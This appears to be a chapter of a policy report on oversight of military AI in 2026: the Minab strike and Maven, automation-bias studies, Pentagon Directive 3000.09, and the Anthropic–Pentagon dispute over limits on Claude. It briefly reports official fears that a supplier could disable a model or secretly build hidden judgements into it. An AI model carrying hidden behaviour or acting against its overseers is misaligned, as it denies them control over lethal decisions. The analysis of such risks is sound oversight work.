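In March, Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said he did not know enough about the Pentagon's use of AI to say whether a person always approved strikes. "I'm not looking for detail like that," he told NOTUS for its article *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*. Adam Smith, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted classified briefings. Rob Wittman, another Republican on the committee, was confident that a human was always in the loop. Senator Mark Kelly told defence officials that Congress had set no clear legal framework for using AI in lethal operations.

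On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified it, according to Common Dreams. On 19 May, Cooper said the investigation was "coming to an end" (*Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, Bloomberg Government, 2026). In July, more than two dozen Democratic senators demanded an unclassified version of the findings within a week. The Pentagon replied that the investigation was continuing, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026).

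By then Central Command had held the investigator's report since April, according to lawmakers. A US official told Cohen that the report needed further work because the failures went back years. Cohen's other sources said commanders had never ordered the full intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike, and that Central Command let only a handful of officers see the evidence. In October Bloomberg reported that officials planned to delay publication until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The findings were still secret on 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

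The Navy's inquiry into the Vincennes was flawed, but the Senate could hold a hearing on it about two months after the shootdown. Nine months after Minab, Congress still had no official answer about Maven's role. Legislators knew about the system and funded it, but they lacked the information they needed to regulate how officers used it.

### Do people correct a machine?

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, these students responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who relied on the instruments alone. Some also followed the aid's wrong advice even though accurate instruments contradicted it.

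Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested the effect in a military setting in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft, and some received advice attributed to a human analyst or to an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. This is a concern for Maven, because Palantir says the number of users has doubled every six months, so many of them must be fairly new to it.

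In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues studied simulated decisions to kill. Participants briefly saw images of enemies and civilians, decided whether to fire a missile from a drone, and then heard a robot's opinion, which was random. When the robot disagreed, they changed their minds about two-thirds of the time. Their accuracy fell from roughly 70% to 50%, no better than guessing.

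Expertise may not be enough to protect people from bad machine advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors, all of whom had taken a course in using AI, 75 minutes to diagnose six cases with advice from a language model. Doctors whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases scored about 73%, against 85% for those whose advice was sound. The trial did not measure how well the doctors would have done without advice.

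None of these experiments tested trained targeting officers using their own systems. Most participants in the first three were amateurs who faced no consequences, and in Holbrook's study they could barely see the evidence, so relying on the robot was less foolish than the result suggests. Officers might be more careful because lives are at stake, or less careful because they are tired and their commanders want more targets. The experiments show that wrong advice can make people perform worse even when they are free to reject it, but they don't measure how often that happens in a command centre.

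### Time saved and how armies spent it

Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, gives the best argument that these tools improve decisions. He told an interviewer that before the tools, analysts spent 97% of their time assembling data and 3% analysing it. An officer who has every source on one screen could use the saved hours to examine each target more closely. Jack Shanahan, Maven's founding director, accepts that the tools are useful but warns of "short-circuiting critical human review".

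In both wars, armies seem to have used much of the saved time for additional targets. One Israeli intelligence officer, in testimony relayed by Ynet, described constant pressure to supply more. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that American systems mainly served to generate as many high-value targets as possible, which left reviewers very little time. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but that average is a poor measure of how long each review took, because many people worked in parallel and analysts had prepared many of the targets long before the war.

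It is also hard to show that AI provides better information. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in bad conditions, while human analysts were correct 84% of the time. The software has improved a great deal since. Shabibi argues that there is still no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm. The rise in civilian deaths mentioned in his title doesn't prove that Maven increased harm, since the intensity of the fighting and the rules of engagement also changed.

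The evidence that approval has become a formality is strongest for Gaza in the first weeks of the war. Even there, the 20-second figure comes from a single source, who also called the human check a "rubber stamp", in the passage of the +972 investigation quoted by Longreads (2024). For the American campaign, the evidence is a single disastrous strike and some anonymous criticism of overconfident staff. Neither government has published how often its officers reject targets the software recommends. A very low rejection rate could mean that the software is excellent or that the officers are careless. To tell which, an outside auditor would have to plant false targets among the real ones and count how many the officers approved.

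## The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons

Officers who use Maven must approve each target before anyone fires. For weapons that can choose and attack a target by themselves, the main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and replaced with a longer version in January 2023. The directive is an internal order, so the department can change it without a vote in Congress.

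The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which predates the 2023 revision, says the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy. But a defence official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said in June 2026 that, according to the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop".

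For decisions to use force, the directive requires only that designers leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment", and neither version defines "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase was vague on purpose, because the right level depends on the circumstances. A commander might therefore satisfy the requirement by deciding when and where to launch a weapon, without seeing what it hits.

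### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets by itself, even if an operator is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may find, track and rank possible targets and time the shot, as long as the operator decides which targets to attack. Software like Maven is at most part of a semi-autonomous system, however little time an officer spends on each approval.

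The 2023 version explains what a specific target group is. A particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies, but a model of tank does not. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, considers this the most significant clarification and says the term had caused considerable confusion.

The directive does not cover mines, unarmed vehicles or cyber weapons. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the revision, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies governed cyber systems.

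### Three signatures, twice

Unless an exemption applies, three officials must approve an autonomous weapon in a "senior review" before formal development and again before fielding.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
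| Human judgement | The design allows appropriate levels of it in the planned use | Controls, doctrine and training have been shown to allow it |
| Limits | The weapon completes attacks within the intended time and area, or else stops or asks an operator | Operators understand its limits and can switch it on and off |
| Mistakes | The design takes account of risks to anything that is not a target | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors changes that could cause failures |
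| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including against enemy countermeasures | Tests have assessed the weapon and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| AI | Plans exist to follow the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI | The weapon's use will follow those principles |
| Law | Lawyers have finished a preliminary review | Lawyers have finished a full review |

Engineers can do early research without approval, because formal development starts only after a preliminary design. But sending a prototype on real operations counts as fielding. A weapon also needs new approvals if its software, mission, surroundings, targets or the expected countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers it. This matters for AI because a software update can change what a weapon attacks while the hardware stays the same.

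Four kinds of weapon need no senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vessels and vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks, as Patriot and Aegis do in their automatic modes;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vessels and vehicles on operations;
- weapons, such as some jammers, that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

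The supervised weapons may select only objects as targets, never people.

The revision tightened some rules and loosened others. Scharre says it added the limit on area, the check on risks to non-targets, and the guidance on which modifications need a fresh review. But testing now has to "provide sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as intended, rather than "ensure" it. The revision also widened the exemptions. A supervised weapon defending a base no longer has to be in the same place as the people it protects, so they may not be able to walk over and shut it down. A new exemption covers weapons defending uncrewed craft, and it isn't limited to sudden or overwhelming attacks. Supervision is most likely to fail in these cases, because a distant supervisor depends on a radio link that an enemy may jam.

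### The waiver

The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Scharre calls this effectively an "escape clause". The directive doesn't define urgent need or specify when a waiver expires.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) named three officials, joined by "and", who could request a waiver, and it did not allow the legal review to be waived. The 2023 text lets any one of four officials make the request and no longer excludes the legal review. A separate paragraph, which the waiver does not cover, still requires the armed services to have lawyers review the weapons they acquire. A waiver would therefore let a weapon go ahead without senior officials confirming that its legality had been checked, but the duty to check would remain.

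### A drone looking for tanks

Suppose the Army wants a drone that circles over a valley for an hour, recognises tanks with its camera and dives on one without an operator's approval. The directive applies because the drone is armed and nobody steers it to the target. If an operator selects a particular column of tanks before launch, the drone is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. If the operator sets it to attack any tank of a certain model in the valley, it is autonomous and needs the review. Giving the operator an abort button would not exempt the drone from review, because it is not being used for defence.

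Before development, the three officials would have to check that the drone could stay within the valley and the hour, and how the design dealt with tractors and buses. If the drone couldn't stay within those limits, it would have to stop or ask for instructions, and if jamming had cut the link, it could only stop. Before fielding, the officials would want to see tests against decoys and camouflage, and evidence that crews understood the camera's common errors. If the Army later modified the drone to attack trucks, it would probably need two new approvals, since trucks are a different kind of target and many belong to civilians.

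Just Security describes a harder case. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that a reconnaissance flight spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The operator selected a specific group, but if the drones search for individual tanks, they have to determine which ones belonged to that group. The directive doesn't make clear whether the swarm is still semi-autonomous. If it counts as semi-autonomous, the Pentagon could field it without any senior official considering this situation.

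The 2012 version exempted a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed craft from the review only if it was designed not to pick new targets after losing contact with its operator. The 2023 version dropped that condition. The practical effect may be small, because a drone designed to pick new targets when cut off has an autonomous mode and so needs the review.

But the exemption depends on what the designers and the military intend, and some drones can do more than their users allow. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the defence company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack. The directive forbids commanders to use a semi-autonomous weapon autonomously without the senior review, but this rule, like the two-man rule in a missile silo, works only as long as people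 obey it.

### How many weapons has the Pentagon reviewed?

The public does not know how many weapons have gone through the Pentagon's senior review or received a waiver. Human Rights Watch (2023) cited a 2019 statement by the Congressional Research Service that the service knew of no weapon that had gone through the review. When campaigners asked in January 2023 if any had, a defence official said he could not comment "on individual weapons systems". No later official count of reviews or waivers appears to be public. The department must be able to produce one, because every request for review goes to the same office. It is unclear whether the number is classified or the department just won't release it.

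Even if the number was zero in 2019, that could mean the Pentagon was cautious, every weapon fitted an exemption, or the procedure failed. Scharre says the 2012 directive did not make clear how to start a review or whom to ask, and nothing in the purchasing process required anyone to check whether a weapon needed one. Programmes must now document why they are exempt, and a working group advises them. Breaking Defense reported that the revised directive, which grew from 15 pages to 24, gave officials a procedure they could follow without imposing major new limits.

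As of mid-2026, Just Security had found no reports that the United States had deployed a fully autonomous weapon for attack, but also no official statement that it had not. Some projects under development, including an armed jet ski, might eventually become fully autonomous weapons.

Two laws require the department to tell Congress more than it tells the public, but neither requires it to wait for Congress's approval. Section 251 of the defence authorization act for 2024 requires the defence secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days after changing the directive. Section 1066 of the 2025 act requires yearly reports to the same committees, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. None of these reports appears to be public, and it isn't clear whether the department has delivered them.

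### Ninety days to rewrite it

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) blames "undue bureaucracy" under earlier presidents for slowing the military's adoption of AI. It also calls for rigorous testing and says commanders remain accountable for how their forces use AI. It does not repeat the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" or tell the secretary to remove it. Part of the policy was to go into a classified annex. According to DefenseScoop (2026), the order reversed several oversight requirements from the Biden administration.

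A week later a Democratic senator, Ruben Gallego, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth with six questions about the rewrite. Gallego (2026) warned that weapons fielded in haste might kill American troops or civilians in allied countries. He suggested that an enemy could provoke such an accident so that the host country would close its bases to American forces. He asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which buys and develops drones for all the services, had any staff assigned to preventing civilian harm. The following week he told NOTUS that he had not yet received a reply.

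Horowitz, who had left government, was less worried. He trusted the military to want weapons that worked reliably.

The deadline was 3 September. It is unclear whether Hegseth met it, so the 2023 version is the latest whose terms are certain.

Meanwhile the Pentagon was reorganising itself to acquire autonomous weapons faster. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group began in late 2025 with a budget of $225 million, and the department's 2027 request for it was about $54 billion (CSIS, *Defining Autonomy*). In July Hegseth created a "direct reporting portfolio manager" for unmanned offensive and defensive systems (Williams 2026, *Under new management*). By November he had issued guidance meant to shorten the approval process for weapons that shoot down drones (Vincent 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Many of those weapons are probably exempt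 from the senior review anyway.

The largest change is the proposed Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command, according to Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*. Combatant commands direct operations, but Hegseth also wants this one to have some of the powers of an armed service. A memorandum of 30 November, obtained by Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, set the timetable:

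| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send instructions to the forces and direct the services on careers in robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Consult Congress about the command's powers |
| 7 January 2027 | Send the president a choice of commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Have the command ready for its first operations |

Creating a combatant command requires an act of Congress. But the memorandum adds that if Congress doesn't legislate, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". So the Pentagon was prepared to build as much of the command as it could without a new law. Congress may not object, since the Senate Armed Services Committee had recommended a command for robotics and autonomous systems in June.

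Liang (2026) reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the department's 2027 request would also cut its testing office's budget by two-thirds. Under the directive, that office oversees the standards for realistic tests, approves test plans for the largest programmes and judges whether the weapons it oversees have met the standards. The services do much of the testing, but they have a stake in the result because they want the weapons. If Congress accepts the cut, the three officials who must approve a weapon before it is fielded could have far less independent evidence, just as the number of weapons is likely to grow. They could follow every rule and still approve a weapon while knowing little about how it fails.

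### Update the definitions or replace them?

Just Security argues that the directive's definitions need only an update. In its view, the basic distinction is sound because it depends on whether a person or a machine selects the target, but the Pentagon should clarify how tightly bounded a specific target group has to be, what happens when the group breaks up, and how the definitions classify AI agents that plan operations and propose courses of action.

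Analysts at CSIS want a new definition of autonomous weapons. They argue that people still picture a drone or a missile, while the important choices are moving into software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and coordinates hundreds or thousands of drones. They would define an autonomous weapon system as "any agent", whether a munition or the software commanding it, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. They want the Pentagon to experiment with autonomy sooner because, they say, Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. However, they also write that nobody has yet fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy".

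The directive already addresses part of their concern. It defines an operator as a person, so a drone that attacks whatever a computer assigns to it is not attacking a target that an operator selected, and can't count as semi-autonomous. But the directive excludes systems that are not weapons, and a programme office could claim that the coordinating software isn't a weapon. Officials might then review the drone but not the software that chooses its targets, or the updates to that software. A sentence explicitly bringing such software under the directive would close this gap, and the rest of the definition could stay as it is.

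Neither proposal sets a minimum for what a person must check before approving a target. A system would still count as semi-autonomous if an officer accepted the computer's recommendation after 20 seconds.

### An executive rule as democratic oversight

The directive is much more open than Eisenhower's instructions were. Anyone can read it, and Gallego could ask precise questions about the rewrite because he knew what the existing text required. It also requires several senior officials to sign off on a weapon before anyone uses it, which nobody did for Patriot's automatic mode.

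The Pentagon can also update an internal rule as the technology changes. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that new inventions could make a policy on AI outdated within six months. The Pentagon's 2023 update added limits as well as exemptions, and Congress might have taken years to agree on the same text.

But everyone who signs, advises or grants a waiver works for the executive branch. The president can order the rule rewritten for any reason, and the June memorandum states that it creates no rights anyone can enforce in court. The public can read the criteria but can't find out whether any weapon has met them. This is civilian control, but there is democratic oversight only when Congress receives the reports it has required and acts on them.

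Congress could keep the flexibility and still set minimum requirements that no secretary could waive. Horowitz, despite his confidence in the military, thinks legislation on the human role in decisions to use force could make a difference. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed writing the review into law. Under the existing law, the committees may not hear of a change to the rule until 30 days after it takes effect. By then, commanders may already be using weapons that the old version would have held back.

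## Company, court and Congress: the 2026 dispute over limits on military AI

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is a rule the executive branch writes for itself. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic tried to impose limits from outside, through a contract that would bar the armed forces from using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused, the government declared it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress had created to keep sabotaged technology out of sensitive government systems.

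### From contract talks to a blacklist

The fullest public account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which draws on both sides' documents. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its terms for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, for example, but always ruled out the two uses. While those terms were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it added an agreement worth up to $200 million.

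That autumn the two sides began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two of them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, from December until early March. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

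On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

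Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, made military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth barred any company that did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The war with Iran began the following day, and American forces used Claude that day, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026).

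### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

Michael set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He thought the risk had grown during the negotiations, because Anthropic had insisted on limits that went beyond the law, asked for an approval role in operations, turned to the press and questioned how the military had used Claude.

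Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that once the Pentagon has a model, the company cannot alter it, switch it off or see what officers ask it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before anyone uses it. The contract gave Anthropic no technical control either, so the company's limits could not block a prohibited use the way a permissive action link, the coded lock on a nuclear weapon, blocks unauthorized arming. Anthropic also had no direct way to find out if the Pentagon broke those limits.

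Michael's complaint about an approval role has more substance. He said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told officials to call the company "in real time" if they needed an exception to one of the limits. The District Court found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any say in operations beyond the limits. But an exception that requires a phone call is of little use in the emergencies where the Pentagon is most likely to want one.

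The complaint that Anthropic questioned an operation is weaker. An Anthropic executive apparently said something to a software contractor about Claude's use in one operation, but the government's record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about law, morality or Claude's competence. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

The government later argued that Anthropic could secretly build its own moral and policy judgements into a model before delivering it. The risk is real because whoever trains a model shapes its behaviour, and tests may miss a hidden flaw. But every AI supplier poses this risk, and signing the Pentagon's clause would not have removed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are opaque, but said Anthropic was different because officials no longer trusted the company.

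Officials did not act as if they feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to keep supplying Claude. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation was signed, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that they were "very close here". In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos.

### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had used two different laws against Anthropic, and the company challenged them in separate courts on 9 March.

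| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court | Federal appeals court, three judges |
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, a procurement law about sabotage of national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Other actions under review | Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on dealings with contractors | None |
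| First ruling | 26 March: blocked the government's actions for the time being | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the government, 2–1 |

The California judge found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, violating the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The judge relied heavily on officials' words. Hegseth had accused the company of "a master class in arrogance", and Michael had cited its dealings with the press as evidence of risk in his memorandum. The government replied that it would have reached the same view if Anthropic had refused in private. But the Pentagon had worked under the same limits for two years without mentioning such a risk, and it acted the day after Amodei's statement.

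The judge also ruled that the government should have let Anthropic respond before punishing it, and that Hegseth had exceeded his powers under Section 3252. That law concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a system, and it does not let the secretary impose a general boycott on a company. It also requires the secretary to find that no less intrusive measure would work, and the record did not show that he had considered any. The ruling protected Anthropic's right to argue for the limits but did not oblige the Pentagon to accept them, and the judge said the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers.

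The appeals court deferred more to the Pentagon. In April it weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision. The majority held that balancing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's responsibility and that he had broken neither the 2018 act nor the Constitution. Judge Karen Henderson dissented over the act's definition of a supply-chain risk.

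Both rulings can stand because they concern separate designations, though they lean opposite ways on the constitutional questions. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) said the appeals court's April order had undone the California injunction, but the order left the injunction in place. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that spring that, as a result of the rulings, Anthropic could not take part in Pentagon contracts and contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work. It also reported that contractors could still use Claude in other work, and that other agencies could use it too.

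On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also said that Hegseth had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

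The court had not ruled on the petition by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive, a small sample for a forecast.

Morse describes the exclusion as immediate and made on urgent national security grounds. Germany's constitutional court refused to let urgency excuse a missing procedure, even when an airliner might be minutes from its target. The Pentagon had negotiated with Anthropic for months and planned to keep using Claude for up to six more, so it had time to hear the company's answer before excluding it.

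### What other companies accepted

In July 2025, Google, OpenAI and xAI won Pentagon agreements of the same size as Anthropic's. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon reportedly also asked other AI companies to allow use for "all lawful purposes". Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who would never hold "any veto power" over it. He was describing his alternatives during a negotiation, so his statement does not establish what each company signed.

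OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the break with Anthropic. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in an internal memorandum that later leaked. The term "safety layer" suggests that OpenAI had negotiated some protection, perhaps a technical one, but a rival's angry memorandum is poor evidence of how well it would work. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic at the D.C. Circuit, so people inside those companies were less united than Hegseth's remark implied.

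Anthropic's influence was limited because the Pentagon had other suppliers. Even if Anthropic's contract had remained intact, the Pentagon could have bought a different model for the two forbidden uses. Grok was reportedly added to Maven, which suggests that Claude could be replaced for at least some tasks.

The limits also covered less than people following the public argument might think, because the dispute was mostly about weapons that the Pentagon might want later. As of April, the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude, or any other leading AI model, inside an autonomous weapon. Officers were using Claude with Maven to help choose targets, which a person then had to approve.

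### The June bills

When the dispute began, Congress had passed no law on how the Pentagon could use AI models or how reliable they had to be. The Congressional Research Service listed several options for Congress, including writing the directive on autonomous weapons into law, requiring more notifications and withholding money for particular uses.

In spring and early summer, members of Congress, mostly Democrats, introduced several bills. Senator Mark Kelly worked with Representative Suhas Subramanyam on one, and Senators Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin each introduced their own. On 8 June Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, the senior Democrats on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee and its Armed Services Committee, introduced another. Liang reports that the Republican majority on the Armed Services Committee accepted text close to the Coons–Reed bill and substantial parts of the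 Kelly–Subramanyam bill into its draft of the annual defence authorization act.

The committee finished the draft on 10 June, five days after Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite its directive. The draft would make the Pentagon's existing review of autonomous weapons a legal requirement and ban using AI for the decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It would also add several requirements related to earlier failures.

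| Requirement in the Senate draft | Earlier failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| People can supervise the system and receive adequate data about what it is doing | The captain of the Vincennes could not see the airliner's altitude on his large screens |
| People can intervene, stop the system and take manual control | In 2003 a Patriot officer readied launchers without realising that one would fire automatically |
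| The system keeps records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets | Nine months after the strike on the school at Minab, Congress had no official account of Maven's role |
| Testers check that it works in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt | Patriot's criteria for one type of missile were so broad that a British jet matched them |
| The Pentagon collects reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses | The Army ignored Hawley's 1992 warning about Patriot's automatic mode |

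The records could make the biggest difference to oversight. After a bad strike, investigators could check what the software had recommended instead of relying on tired officers' memories. The repository might also reveal a pattern of near misses before anyone died, if crews reported them honestly.

The draft has weaknesses too. It keeps the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and explains it mainly in terms of what people must be able to do. A supervisor who is able to stop an attack may still not have time to decide whether to do so. Nothing in Liang's account suggests that the draft adds a minimum check on target approvals, which the directive lacks. The draft also requires systems to follow Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can change.

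O'Shaughnessy and Oyer write that Kelly's provision would effectively override Trump's order by preventing the Pentagon from removing people from decisions to kill. This overstates its effect, because the directive that the draft would turn into law already allows weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. The provision could, however, stop a defence secretary from abolishing the review without a vote in Congress.

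On surveillance, the other subject of Anthropic's dispute, the committee's text was less specific than the Democratic senators' other proposals.

The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI. The Pentagon could expand their use and also test them better, but the draft relies on the same office whose budget the Pentagon had asked to cut to do that testing.

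The committee voted 18 to 9 to send the whole bill to the Senate. Kelly voted against it even though it included his own provision, citing its $1.15 trillion cost and Trump's defiance of Congress in going to war with Iran.

### The compromise bill of December

The House of Representatives wrote its own version. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) found the House generally friendlier to industry and the Senate sometimes more rigid. By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, but *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared it with the Senate committee's text. That month, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include the limits on military AI.

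The compromise, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December. It has sections on standards for networked autonomous weapons used against small drones, autonomy in uncrewed surface vessels, and drone-centred reconnaissance units.

It is unclear whether the compromise kept the Senate committee's framework. The sections on drones and vessels don't show whether it did, because a bill can promote autonomy in one section and restrict it in another.

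### Should a supplier set the limits?

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, filed the only outside brief for the government at the appeals court. It argued that decisions about war must stay with officials accountable to the president and the public, according to its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. On this view, a supplier that can withhold, alter or attach conditions to a critical technology creates a danger even if it does not intend sabotage. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, likewise said that operational control belonged to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company".

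This is a serious objection, because voters did not elect Amodei and cannot remove him. A company that can set humane conditions on the use of its product can also set self-serving ones, and it can drop either when it likes. Anthropic had already given up most of its restrictions in the negotiations.

But refusing to sell something for a particular use is different from commanding an army. Anthropic could not stop an operation, and the Pentagon could buy from someone else. The objection would be stronger if the armed forces depended on a single supplier in wartime. The Pentagon may have been closer to such dependence than Hegseth admitted, since it gave itself six months to stop using a product it had called a threat.

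The Pentagon's clause also left less to elected lawmakers than it appeared to. The phrase "all lawful uses" made the limits depend on the law, but Congress had set few limits on the uses in dispute, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive on autonomous weapons. In practice, the clause left the decision largely to the executive.

A contract is a poor substitute for a law in that situation. It binds one supplier, and the public may never see it. Anthropic's contract was also almost impossible to enforce, because the company could not observe how the Pentagon used Claude. Legislators can set limits for every supplier, demand records, and punish officials who ignore the limits.

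Anthropic's public refusal probably did more for democratic oversight than its contract did. Legislators started asking questions about Patriot's automatic mode after people had died, but in 2026 they were debating limits before the Pentagon was known to have put a leading AI model in an autonomous weapon. The war with Iran and Trump's order to rewrite the directive also put pressure on Congress.

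The next company may be less willing to speak. Trade associations told the District Court that their members feared similar punishment, and CCIA complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling had increased uncertainty for contractors. Developers know better than almost anyone how their models fail. If they keep quiet to protect their contracts, Congress will have to rely on what the Pentagon chooses to report.

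## Keeping AI out of the nuclear launch decision

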